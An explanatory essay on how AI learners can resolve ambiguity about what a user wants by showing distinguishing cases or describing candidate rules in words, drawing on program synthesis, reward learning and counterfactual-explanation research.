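# Contrastive Examples and Verbal Descriptions as Ways for an AI to Surface Competing Hypotheses

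## Why a learner can hold several objectives that fit the same evidence

An AI system that works for someone has to infer part of what that person wants. It uses their instructions, examples, corrections or demonstrations to build a rule or a score that it applies to new situations. This evidence is finite, and several rules often fit all of it. A system that picks one without asking may behave well for weeks before doing something its user never wanted. It can instead show the user cases where the rules give different results, or describe the rules in words. Work on this choice comes from programming by example (where software writes a program from sample inputs and outputs), robotics, explainable AI and the psychology of teaching.

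The learner is the AI system, and a candidate objective is any hypothesis about what the person wants that fits everything the learner has seen. The learner surfaces these candidates by showing them to the person, who can then choose among them or reject them all. The channel is the form it uses to do this, which can be cases, words or both.

### The set of objectives that fit

Suppose a scheduling assistant has seen its user decline three meetings, all of which started early, were long and included people from outside the company. The rules "decline early meetings", "decline long meetings" and "decline external meetings" each explain all three refusals.

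The number of candidates depends on which rules the learner will consider. Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of meeting, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of marking each kind "accept" or "decline". The three refusals all concern the same kind, so they fix one of the eight entries, and 128 rules still fit. If the learner considers only rules of the form "decline if all of these features are present", it has just eight, ranging from "decline everything" to "decline only what is early, long and external", and all eight fit the refusals.

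In machine learning, the set of hypotheses that still fit the evidence is called the version space, a term from a framework that Tom Mitchell set out in 1977. In the notation of *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018), if H is the set of hypotheses under consideration and Z the labelled examples so far, the version space is H(Z) = {h ∈ H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in Z}. Mitchell's framework, as *Universal Imitation Games* (2024) describes it, tracks this set by its most specific and most general hypotheses. In the scheduling example, "Decline everything" is among the most general and the three-part rule is among the most specific.

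Researchers in reward learning, where the learner infers a numerical score for behaviour, call the set of objectives that fit the evidence the feasible set. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat each piece of feedback as confining the true reward to a set of rewards, so the candidates are the rewards that belong to all of these sets. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary candidate and treat it as the true reward, without estimating how much loss a wrong choice could cause. They propose choosing the action whose worst loss over all the candidates is smallest. This lets the learner act without asking anyone, but they accept that the worst loss may still be too large, in which case the learner needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

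The set of objectives that fit the same evidence can be large. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026) describes a user, Alice, who wants software to blur every face in her photos except her own, and who supplies one edited picture. A program that blurs everyone but Alice reproduces the picture, but so does one that blurs everyone who is not smiling, or everyone who is not blonde. In the paper's image-editing tasks, the list of programs consistent with two examples had about 1,100 entries on average.

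Instructions can also fit several objectives. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm carrying a mug past a table, a laptop and a person while its user says "Stay away". The instruction doesn't specify what to stay away from, and the demonstrated path may also fit several answers. The paper's simulated users could have 242 different preferences over only five features, each of which a user might seek, avoid or ignore.

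People facing this kind of gap often guess. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) showed participants sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which contains both an animal and an outdoor location, and asked them to work out which feature decided the label. After one example of each label and an instruction with the key word blanked out, participants mostly scored around 50%, which is chance. When the instruction named the feature, they scored perfectly on all but one task. On sentences with a negation, however, they scored 100% even without the key word, perhaps because a "not" stands out to people. A habit of noticing such words resolves the ambiguity only when the learner and the person share it.

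### When more of the same evidence does not help

Collecting more data cannot always resolve the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the fact that no number of expert demonstrations can separate two reward functions that produce exactly the same expert behaviour. They add that ambiguity does no harm where all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome in the intended use. For example, doubling every number in a reward function does not change the best course of action, so nobody needs to ask which version is correct. Likewise, the scheduling assistant can leave its three rules unresolved as long as every new meeting has either all three features (early, long and external) or none of them.

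Comparisons can fail to distinguish reward functions that favour different behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this for tasks that end on success or failure. In these tasks, two reward functions that differ only by a constant can favour different behaviour, yet the standard model of human choice predicts identical preferences from both. For example, a small bonus for every time step may let an agent earn more reward by delaying the end of the task, but the bonus cancels out when a person compares two clips of equal length.

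Demonstrations bring a further problem, because indifference and neglect look alike. In the example that Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use, someone teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the distance does not matter, or perhaps the teacher had too much else to attend to. They model the chance of seeing a trajectory τ as

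P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably the demonstrations reflect that care. If βᵢ is close to zero the whole term vanishes whatever θᵢ may be, and it vanishes just as well if θᵢ is zero. The data cannot tell the two apart. The robot has to ask.

### One case and one sentence

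A distinguishing case is a single situation in which at least two candidate objectives call for different behaviour. For the assistant, a short internal meeting at 9 a.m. will do. Under "decline early" it would refuse the invitation, and under the other two rules it would accept. If the user refuses, only "decline early" survives from the list of three. If the user accepts, "long" and "external" are both still open and the assistant needs another case, say a long internal meeting at 3 p.m. (Picking the case that will eliminate most is a search problem with a literature of its own.)

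The assistant could also write: "I can't tell whether you turned these meetings down because they started early, because they ran long, or because people from outside were coming." This is a verbal description, which states in ordinary language a rule, feature or uncertainty meant to apply beyond one case. A single reply might settle the question. It might also add something that an accept button can't express, such as "early ones, but only if they're long too". But the user has to know their own reason and mean roughly the same thing by "early" as the assistant does. The description also has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the assistant would in fact do.

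### Content, medium and reply

Comparisons of "examples" with "words" tend to change several things at once. A question can be about one case or a general rule. It can show the raw case, as it would appear in the user's calendar, or use text. It can call for a label for the case, a choice from a list, or a new demonstration. These three features can vary independently, as four versions of the assistant's question show.

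| What the assistant presents | Content | Medium | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 9 a.m. invitation in the calendar, with accept and decline buttons | One case | Raw case | Label |
| "Imagine a short internal meeting at 9 a.m. Would you go?" | One case | Text | Label |
| "Is it the early start, the length or the outside guests?" | General rule | Text | Choice from a list |
| "I'm unsure whether length matters. Please sort next week's invitations with that in mind." | General rule | Text | Demonstration |

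In robotics, the distinction between replies goes back to *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012). A robot can perform a motion and ask whether it was right (a label query), set up a situation and ask the teacher to act in it (a demonstration query), or ask whether some feature matters (a feature query). Cakmak and Thomaz also had 12 people learn simple tasks from videos and recorded their questions. Feature queries made up 82% of the questions, yet 62% of all questions involved handling or pointing at the objects. For example, a participant would hold the block while asking whether the grip mattered. So general content can be expressed with objects and gestures as well as words, and a person can also describe a single hypothetical case in words.

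Few experiments vary the medium of a question while keeping its content and the form of the reply fixed. Barnaby and colleagues compared their written multiple-choice questions with the older method. Participants in one condition read a description and picked an outcome, while those in the other worked out the full output for a concrete input, typing whole tables where the task required it. Because the medium and the form of reply both changed, a difference in scores cannot be attributed to the wording alone. Merker and colleagues came closer to isolating the medium. Their robot either simply requested a demonstration, or first acted out what it had learned so far, or first named the feature it was unsure of in a fixed sentence. The reply was always a demonstration, but acting out and naming still differed in both content and medium.

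When a learner surfaces its candidate rules, it is informing a person who knows the answer. Many studies of showing and telling test only the opposite direction, in which the person who knows the answer informs the learner. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired up 416 people in a game in which the teacher knew which objects earned points and the pupil did not. Teachers either sent chat messages or played a round while the pupil watched. The objects had three two-valued features (colour, shape and fill), which gives eight kinds, as with the meetings. Pupils learned complicated rules better from messages. But those teachers knew the rule they were describing, whereas a learner that surfaces its candidates is unsure which rule is right and has to convey how they disagree. Applying the result to surfacing therefore needs some further argument.

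In practice, a single exchange can carry information in both directions. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) found in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* that research often treats the two directions separately, as work on learning algorithms and work on communication interfaces. When a robot shows two ways of moving a chair leg, towards the table and away from it, and asks which is better, it collects a preference, and the person watching learns that the robot does not know where the leg should go.

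### What counts as success

Answer accuracy is how often a person's reply matches what they want. Experimenters usually assign the goal so they can check replies against it. Barnaby and colleagues gave each participant a short task description and an example, then scored every answer against the known correct program. This measures whether people can understand the question, but it is less informative about users who have not decided what they want.

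The number of questions a method asks measures the burden on the person, but it means little without knowing how often the method finds the intended program. On tasks that involved restructuring nested data files, one of the older methods that Barnaby and colleagues tested stopped after 2.6 rounds on average, against 5.6 for their own tool, Socrates. Although a simulated user answered every question correctly, the older method found the intended program in only 63% of the tasks, while Socrates found it in all of them.

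That last figure measures recovery of the right objective. For programs, this means the chosen program must behave like the intended one on all possible inputs. For robots, recovery is a matter of degree. In simulation, Merker and colleagues took the 20 trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest and scored them with the true reward.

An assistant can recover the right objective only if that objective is on its list. Suppose the three refused meetings also fell on Fridays, and the user simply keeps Fridays free, a rule the assistant hasn't listed. The assistant asks about a short internal meeting at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday and a long internal one on a Wednesday afternoon, and the user accepts both. These truthful answers leave the assistant with only "decline external", which is the wrong rule. Detecting a missing objective therefore needs its own measure, which experiments seldom include.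 The sample question about Alice's photo does offer "none of the above", but the starting list in the Socrates experiments always contained the intended program, so a perfect recovery score there doesn't measure whether the system can detect a missing objective.

The remaining measure is resistance to misleading use, meaning how hard it is for a learner or its builder to use the channel to win approval for an objective that the person would reject. Real cases can mislead by selection, as when an assistant asks only about afternoon meetings and the person never learns how it treats morning ones. A sentence can mislead more directly, by describing a rule that the assistant does not follow.

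### Show, tell or combine

The argument for showing examples is that people can judge a concrete meeting without knowing which features the learner uses or what it calls them. A second experiment by Sumers and colleagues, which studied teaching, gives this some support. When teachers could no longer see the objects' colours and shapes, teaching by message became much less effective, while teaching by demonstration was barely affected.

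Those who favour telling answer that a person shown a case has to guess what the question is about, while a sentence can name the feature at issue and cover every future meeting at once. *Show or Tell?* (2020), a separate paper on the same kind of teaching game, describes the choice as a trade-off over who has to do the inferring. Showing is easy for the sender but leaves the receiver to work out the reason, whereas telling requires the sender to work out what the receiver does not yet know. When a learner surfaces its competing hypotheses, it is the sender, so telling moves that work from the person to the learner.

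The third position is to use both, because each can resolve the other's ambiguity. Hwang and colleagues argue that when people teach robots, a demonstration shows how to act and an instruction picks out what matters. "Stay away" and a path that bends around the laptop are each ambiguous alone but clear together. Similarly, an assistant surfacing competing hypotheses could show the user the 9 a.m. invitation next to a sentence explaining why it is asking.

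## Showing a case on which the candidates disagree

Someone who could never write down a rule for her calendar can still tell whether she would accept a 9 a.m. invitation. The assistant can run its candidate rules on that invitation to see what each one actually does, so it doesn't have to describe them correctly.

Researchers in programming by example came to favour showing people cases partly because showing them the program had worked poorly. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, discuss FlashFill, an Excel feature that completes a column from one or two sample entries, and FlashExtract, which pulls data out of text files. Users gained little confidence from reading the generated program, even when they could code. One Microsoft-certified expert wrote of a FlashExtract program, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." Le and colleagues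 add that people are often unsure what they want in corner cases they haven't yet met. A well-chosen example shows them one of these cases.

In the older approach, the user checks the results and supplies another example wherever a result is wrong. This works for a dozen rows, but in a large spreadsheet users miss errors or stop checking too soon. The system, unlike the user, can work out where the candidates disagree, so Le and colleagues argue that it should choose which question to ask.

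### From candidates to a question

The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a set of candidates that fit the evidence so far.
2. Run every candidate on a pool of inputs, such as next month's invitations.
3. Find the inputs on which at least two candidates give different outputs, and choose one of them.
4. Ask the person what should happen on that input.
5. Discard the candidates that give any other output. Repeat until the survivors agree on the whole pool.

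Step 2 is hard because there can be too many candidate programs to compare. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) estimates that up to 10²⁰ programs may fit a single example in a realistic data-transformation language. Its learner therefore uses a sample of programs, some from the top of its ranking and some chosen at random, and weights each by its estimated probability. It also groups similar inputs and tries only a few from each group.

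In the last step, the learner needs a rule for when to stop asking questions, so that it corrects a wrong program without wasting the person's time on one that is already right. Tiwari and colleagues have the learner stop when the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold. Le and colleagues score each possible question by how much ambiguity it would resolve, and the learner asks only if the score is high enough.

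### Which case to ask about

Two rules for step 3 are in common use. Write V for the set of remaining candidates and Vₐ(x) for those that give answer a on case x. The first rule looks at the least helpful answer the person could give, and picks the case that still eliminates the largest share of candidates:

E(x) = 1 − maxₐ |Vₐ(x)| / |V|.

Barnaby and colleagues call this quantity disambiguation power. They use it to score written questions, but it applies unchanged to cases.

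The second rule, expected information gain, takes account of how likely each candidate is. The learner's uncertainty, or entropy, is −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h) over the candidates h, measured in bits. The chance of answer a on case x is the total probability of the candidates that give it:

P(a | x) = Σ P(h) over all h with h(x) = a.

If the person always answers correctly, the expected gain from the case equals the entropy of the answer:

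G(x) = −Σₐ P(a | x) log₂ P(a | x).

So the learner should ask about the case whose answer it is least able to predict.

Suppose the scheduling assistant holds three equally likely rules, "decline early", "decline long" and "decline external". Its uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. It shows the user a short internal meeting at 9 a.m., which only the first rule would refuse. The answer is "decline" with probability 1/3 and "accept" with probability 2/3, so the case yields

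−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

An acceptance leaves two rules, and the assistant needs a second case to decide between them, so it needs 1.67 cases on average. No single case could guarantee an answer, because a yes/no reply carries at most one bit, which is too little to distinguish three rules. The worst-case score of this meeting is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, the same as for any other yes/no case that splits the three rules.

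The best case to show depends on which rules the assistant is considering. If it also considers combinations, it has eight rules to tell apart, including "decline everything". Only two of them call for declining the short internal 9 a.m. meeting, so that case now scores 1/4 and yields 0.811 bits if all eight are equally likely. A long internal meeting at 9 a.m. yields a full bit, because four rules call for declining it and four for accepting it. Three meetings of this kind, each lacking a different one of the three features, are enough to identify any of the eight rules.

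The two selection rules can also disagree. Suppose we add a fourth rule, "decline Fridays", to the three simple ones. The user has grumbled about mornings, so the assistant gives "decline early" a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. A short internal meeting at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday separates "decline early" from the other three rules. Its expected information gain is 0.881 bits, but an acceptance would eliminate only one rule in four. If the meeting includes an outside guest, the rules split two against two, so either answer eliminates half of them, but the expected gain drops to 0.722 bits. Worst-case elimination therefore selects the meeting with the guest, while information gain selects the one without. Which is better depends on how far the assistant can trust its 70% estimate.

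Both rules look only one question ahead. Tiwari and colleagues show that finding the shortest full plan of questions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, so they choose one question at a time. This loses little in simple settings. For example, when the unknown is a number's position in a sorted list and every position is equally likely, their rule reproduces binary search.

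### Questions from the user's own file

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) compared this kind of question with a verbal alternative. Its tool, FlashProg, extracts structured data from documents. The user highlights a few items, and the tool looks for programs that would highlight the rest. Up to 10³⁰ programs might fit the user's examples.

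The Program Navigation interface paraphrased the top-ranked program in English and offered up to five alternatives for each part of it. The English could be hard to follow. In the paper's example, the correct rule for finding a list of authors is to extract "everything between first whitespace and first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase", which Mayer and colleagues concede even a programmer would not easily come up with.

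The other interface, Conversational Clarification, ran the top-ranked program and up to ten variants on the user's document, then displayed a question about the first place where their highlighting differed. The user might choose whether an author's name should read "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards", or reject both candidates by choosing to highlight nothing there. Each reply became a new example. This method is simpler than either formula above because it uses the first disagreement instead of searching for the most informative one.

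In the user study, 29 people extracted data from three files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a bioinformatics log. Each person did one task with the basic highlighting tool alone, one with Program Navigation added and one with Conversational Clarification added. Mayer and colleagues counted errors at places in each file that they had picked in advance as easy to get wrong.

People made fewer errors with Conversational Clarification than with the basic tool (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with Program Navigation (p = 0.06), a result the paper counts as significant although it misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The two interfaces did not differ significantly, and neither changed the time people took. The study therefore supports asking about cases over asking nothing, but it provides much less evidence on whether cases work better than verbal descriptions.

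Participants' preferences were clearer. They rated Conversational Clarification 5.4 and Program Navigation 4.2 on a seven-point scale of usefulness. When the feature was available, 27 of them used the clarifying questions and only 13 opened the program view. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the questions had an advantage because they appeared without the user asking, whereas users had to notice a mistake before turning to the program view. That difference is unrelated to whether a tool presents hypotheses through cases or words. More than 50 other people quit the study before the last task, so those who finished may have been unusually patient with the tool.

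Neither interface made people significantly more willing to trust the program on other files. People had some reason for caution, since every clarifying question came from the file on the screen.

### Tests that a language model writes

TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, uses a language model to make up the cases, so it does not need a file of them. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. A developer describes a function in ordinary language. The model writes many versions of the function and many tests, each pairing an input with a proposed output. The system runs the versions on the tests, picks one test and asks the developer whether that test is right.

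"Yes" eliminates every version that gives a different output on that input, and "no" eliminates every version that gives the proposed output. The developer can also reply "undefined", for instance if a test takes the square root of −4, and that reply eliminates no versions.

To choose the test, the version that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe scores each test by how evenly it divides the candidates:

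s(t) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|),

where G⁺ holds the versions that pass test t and G⁻ those that fail it. As long as no version crashes, this puts the tests in the same order as worst-case elimination.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a small example in which a developer asks for the elements that two lists share. Under the first proposed test, [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3], and the developer approves it. Under the second, [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. The developer rejects it, which eliminates every candidate that keeps duplicates. Nobody had to mention duplicates or think of them beforehand.

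As evidence that the approach works, Lahiri cites the 2024 user study, in which developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. He describes the 15 participants as professional developers, but the original paper lists nine of them under academia. Each participant did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. All three assistants started from the same five pieces of code, one correct and four with bugs, and the participant had to find the correct one. The first assistant showed all five. The second asked the participant to approve or reject two tests, then removed the code that conflicted with the answers. The third gave the inputs and asked the participant to supply the outputs.

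The 84% is for the second assistant. For the third, it was 64%, not significantly different from the 40% for the first. Both assistants that asked questions lowered participants' reported mental effort, but neither significantly changed the time taken. Part of the benefit may come from the shorter list, since participants who answered correctly had three or four pieces of code left to compare, while the others had five. The tests also gave them something to run.

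In one task, participants were better at approving a correct output than at supplying it themselves. They had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list that should start at 0. When they saw the list [1,2,4,6] with the proposed answer 0, everyone approved it. When the third assistant hid the answer, half of them said 3. A proposed output can therefore make a case easier to judge, but it can also sway people. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might not have caught the mistake if the assistant had proposed 3.

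One wrong reply in this loop removes every correct version of the code, and no later question can bring them back. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question. A learner could also give contradicted candidates a low probability instead of removing them, as reward learning usually does with doubtful answers.

A few replies help a lot if they are correct. Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who always answers correctly, using a standard set of short Python problems. One yes/no question raised the share of problems that GPT-4-turbo solved with its top-ranked answer from 70% to 81%. Four more questions raised it to 83%.

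### When no input in the pool separates the candidates

Step 5 stops when the surviving candidates agree on every case in the pool, and critics of examples object most strongly to this step. Barnaby and colleagues argue that most methods based on labelled cases guarantee a correct program only for a fixed set of inputs. If every invitation next month is either both long and external or neither, the assistant will find no case that separates those two rules. It may then pick one and get the first long internal meeting wrong.

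The assistant can solve this for the meetings by inventing one of each of the eight kinds, since rules that agree on all eight agree on every meeting. The possible inputs to a program that handles text can't be listed this way, so the learner has to search for one on which the candidates disagree. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the candidates always agree.

Language models have improved the search. *BACE* (2026), a method for generating code, uses a model when two candidates behave identically on every test so far. The model is given the tests that both pass, to help it guess where they might differ, and writes a script that produces new inputs. When the candidates' outputs differ on an input, the system records both outputs as rival tests. *BACE* then weighs these tests statistically, but a learner could surface the disagreement by asking a person about the same input.

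Nandan and Kumar (2025), in *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks*, measured how often such inputs distinguish the intended reading of a request from the others. They gave a model short, ambiguous requests and had it propose inputs on which the meaning might be unclear, with help from a tool that looks for edge cases in the code. On three requests with 16 reasonable readings each, the inputs distinguished between 94% and 99.7% of the other readings from the intended one.

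The 94% came from the request "Find the first vowel in s". The intended reading was the vowel that comes first in the order a, e, i, o, u, and its closest rival was the vowel that comes first in the text. The word "education" separates them, because the intended reading gives "a" and the rival gives "e", but the proposed inputs separated them in only 12% of runs. The final program followed the rival in 95 runs out of 100 and never followed the intended reading. Eliminating most of the candidates is therefore a poor measure of success, because those that survive tend to be similar to the right one and their errors are hard to spot.

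A different request, to count the digits in a number, failed for another reason. When the intended reading was to count distinct digits, the inputs distinguished it from the competing reading every time, but the model did not use the correct answers it received and wrote the wrong program in all 25 runs. TiCoder avoids this failure by running its candidates and deleting those that conflict with an answer.

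Another solution is to reason about whole classes of inputs at once, as Barnaby and colleagues do with Socrates. This shifts the focus from single cases to descriptions.

### Pairs of trajectories

A robot learning a reward function can show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. It can rarely ask for the correct output instead, because a person can't write down the ideal movement of an arm. In active reward learning, the robot chooses the pair itself, and a good pair is one that its candidate reward functions rank differently.

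People's choices between trajectories are noisy, so the usual model makes the better one only more likely to win:

P(A preferred | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_θ(B) − R_θ(A))),

where R_θ(A) is the total reward of trajectory A under candidate θ. Take the arm that carries a mug while its user says "Stay away". The robot considers three equally likely candidates: keep away from the person, from the laptop or from the table. It shows path A, which swings wide of the person but passes close to the laptop, and path B, which does the reverse. Both pass equally close to the table. Suppose the gap in reward is 2 for the candidates that care about the difference.

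| Candidate | Chance of choosing A | Probability after the user chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the person | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Keep away from the table | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Keep away from the laptop | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The reply eliminates nothing. It shifts probability between candidates, which makes the method more forgiving of a mistaken answer than TiCoder's and also slower.

Noise changes the selection rule as well. Information gain is now the entropy of the predicted answer minus the part that would remain even if the robot knew the right candidate:

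G(A, B) = Ent(average prediction) − average of Ent(prediction under each θ),

where Ent is the entropy in bits. Here the first term is 1 bit and the second about 0.685, which leaves 0.315. Without the second term the rule would go badly wrong. Two identical trajectories would look like an excellent question, since the robot cannot predict which of them the user will pick, but the answer would teach it nothing.

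In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the time-step bonus cancels out between clips of equal length, so no such pair can separate candidates that differ only in that bonus. A pair of unequal length would separate them under the formula above. The limit comes from which pairs the designers let the robot show, much as it came from the pool of inputs in the case of programs.

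### What no example can remove

A deeper objection is that examples cannot eliminate certain unwanted programs, however many inputs the learner tries, as Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) prove in *Programming Not Only by Example*. In their setting, a program is a chain of operations from a fixed vocabulary, and the user can read it. In one task, the user wants to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a text, but the system keeps offering programs that use `min`, which picks the alphabetically first item. The user sees that `min` has no place in this task and wants to exclude it.

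The proof takes four steps:

1. An example consists of an input and the output the user wants. It eliminates a program only if the program gives a different output on that input.
2. Call the program the user wants m*. Every correct example then shows what m* does on some input.
3. Suppose another program m contains the unwanted operation but computes the same function as m*. Its output matches that of m* on every input, so no correct example can eliminate it.
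4. The unwanted operation therefore stays among the candidates, however many examples the user gives.

This depends on such a program m existing, and it usually does. Some operations have an inverse. For example, reversing a list twice leaves it as it was, so adding two reversals to a correct program doesn't change its results. Other operations do nothing in certain contexts, such as converting a list into a list. Even `min` can be added without changing the result. The correct program ends with a two-letter string, so splitting that string into two-letter pieces gives only one piece, and `min`, which picks the alphabetically first piece, returns the same string.

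Defenders of examples can reasonably reply that a program does no harm if it gives the right output on every input. The scheduling assistant's user cares which meetings it declines, not how it stores the rule. The reply is weaker when people care about the program's internals, as developers do when they have to read and maintain the code, and may want it to run fast. The reply also fails if the program later receives inputs on which an operation that seemed to do nothing has an effect.

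A second reply is that the learner can prefer simpler candidates and so drop the idle operations without asking the user. That helps only if the simpler program is still among the candidates. Peleg and colleagues point out that many systems save effort by keeping only one program from each group that behaves the same on the examples, and the program they keep may not be the simplest.

Defenders can also include intermediate results in a case. Reversing a list twice doesn't change the final output, but a user who sees the list after each step can notice the reversals and object to them. Similarly, a robot can show the mug's whole path as well as where it ends up.

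Peleg and colleagues then tested how much the problem matters in practice. They divided 32 developers into three groups. The first could respond to a proposed program only with further examples, the second could only mark pieces of the code to keep or remove, and the third could do both. The table gives the number of sessions that ended with a correct program.

| Task | Examples only | Marking code only | Both |
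|---|---|---|---|
| Build a histogram | 11 of 11 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Count the non-empty lines | 8 of 11 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 11 |
| Find the most frequent word | 9 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 11 |

The examples-only group did best on all three tasks by this count. If we leave out sessions the developer abandoned, the group with both tools moves slightly ahead on the second task. The numbers are small with or without those sessions.

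The proof had practical consequences. On the first two tasks, 18 of the 19 working programs in the examples-only group contained something superfluous. Useless operations kept coming back, and one developer complained that the system "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do". Developers who could both give examples and mark code chose to mark code about two-thirds of the time. Each round of marking was quicker. On the histogram task, the median round took 60 seconds in the code-only group and 132 seconds in the examples-only group. But marking took more rounds, and total time did not differ significantly on any task.

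These developers had to invent their own examples, which is slow. To rule out a program that uses `min`, the user must understand why it has worked so far, then write a text whose most frequent pair of letters is not the first alphabetically. A learner that selects distinguishing cases does this work itself. Peleg and colleagues also asked an expert who knew the target program to solve 14 tasks in as few rounds as possible. The expert saw an average of 3.0 candidate programs per task with examples alone, 5.5 with code marking alone, and 3.9 with both.

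## Showing the smallest change that alters the outcome

A learner needs at least two candidates before it can look for a case that separates them. Many systems keep only one model, but the people it affects may still want to know what its decisions depend on. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest giving them a counterfactual, which is a slightly altered version of the actual case for which the model gives a different output. In their example, a bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her it would have approved the loan if she earned £45,000. Without understanding the model, she can check that the bank has her income right, contest the refusal, or reapply when she earns more.

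### Finding the nearest change

Training a model usually means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's internal weights until its outputs are right. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and adjust the input:

min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f is the model, x the actual case, x′ the changed case, y′ the target output and d a distance. The first term is large when the output is far from y′, and the second grows as x′ moves away from x. The program solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

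The distance decides which change counts as smallest. They recommend

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it typically varies across people. A change of £1,000 is therefore small if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, also tends to leave most features untouched, which makes the result easier to explain.

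Their test on law students' records shows how much the results depend on the choice of distance measure. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For each of five students, the program looked for the nearest case with an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, it proposed earlier grade averages of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, although the five real averages ran from 2.4 to 3.7. With the recommended distance and the same network, it changed the exam scores and left the grade averages as they were.

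The counterfactuals for the two black students in that test changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, while those for the three white students changed only the exam scores. Race clearly affected the network's predictions, but a white student who saw only her own counterfactual couldn't have known this from it. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual is no evidence that the model ignores it.

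### The outcome the person expected

Research on how people explain things to one another also supports using counterfactuals. Miller (2017) reviews this research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and concludes that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls the actual event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut. If the foil is turning on the air conditioning, the same answer doesn't explain her choice, because being hot is a reason to do either.

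The foil is a different outcome, whereas a counterfactual changes a cause. A program needs the foil before it can look for a counterfactual, because the foil is the y′ in the formula. A refused loan has one obvious foil, which is approval. But if the scheduling assistant can decline, accept or propose a later time, "Why did you decline?" has two possible foils, and each may need its own counterfactual. Miller notes that people often leave the foil unsaid, so the program has to ask for it or guess.

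A learner also has reason to find out the foil because what a user expected is evidence about what she wants. A user who asks why the assistant declined a meeting rather than accepting it probably expected it to accept.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that Ruben doubts whether all causal explanation is contrastive, and thinks traditional theories can handle the contrastive cases anyway. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people asking out of curiosity may want the full causal story, with no foil in mind. The practical argument for contrast doesn't depend on this dispute. *Explaining Explanations in AI* points out that explaining one event is easier than explaining a whole model. But covering only one event is also a weakness for someone checking a learned objective, because she cares more about the next hundred meetings than about the last one.

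### One model on two cases, two models on one case

A counterfactual for a model h is a case x′ that is close to the actual case x but produces a different output, so h(x′) ≠ h(x). A distinguishing case is instead a single case x for which two candidate models produce different outputs, so h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x).

Sometimes the smallest change that alters the outcome also separates the competing hypotheses. The three refused meetings were all early, long and external. Suppose the assistant is acting on "decline early", while "decline long" and "decline external" also fit. The nearest counterfactual moves a refused meeting to 3 p.m. and leaves it long and external. The assistant would now accept it under "decline early" but still refuse it under the other two rules. A bank's letter gives a counterfactual only as information, but the assistant can ask the user, "Should I have accepted this at 3 p.m.?"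 If the user says yes, only "decline early" still fits, and if the user says no, that rule is ruled out.

This overlap occurs because the candidate rules all fit the evidence and so give the same answer on the original meeting. At the counterfactual, the answer from the rule in use changes. The user's reply there decides between that rule and any rival whose answer stays the same, but it can't separate the rule from a rival whose answer also changes.

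Such rivals can matter. Suppose the assistant is considering all eight combinations of features and acting on the narrowest, "decline only what is early, long and external". The 3 p.m. meeting is again a counterfactual, but the assistant would also accept it under the other three rules that include an early start. If the user approves, four rules remain possible, including "decline early". She may well conclude that the assistant now declines early meetings, when it would accept a short internal one at 9 a.m.

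A distinguishing case need not be a counterfactual. For example, the short internal meeting at 9 a.m. would still be declined under "decline early", just as the original was.

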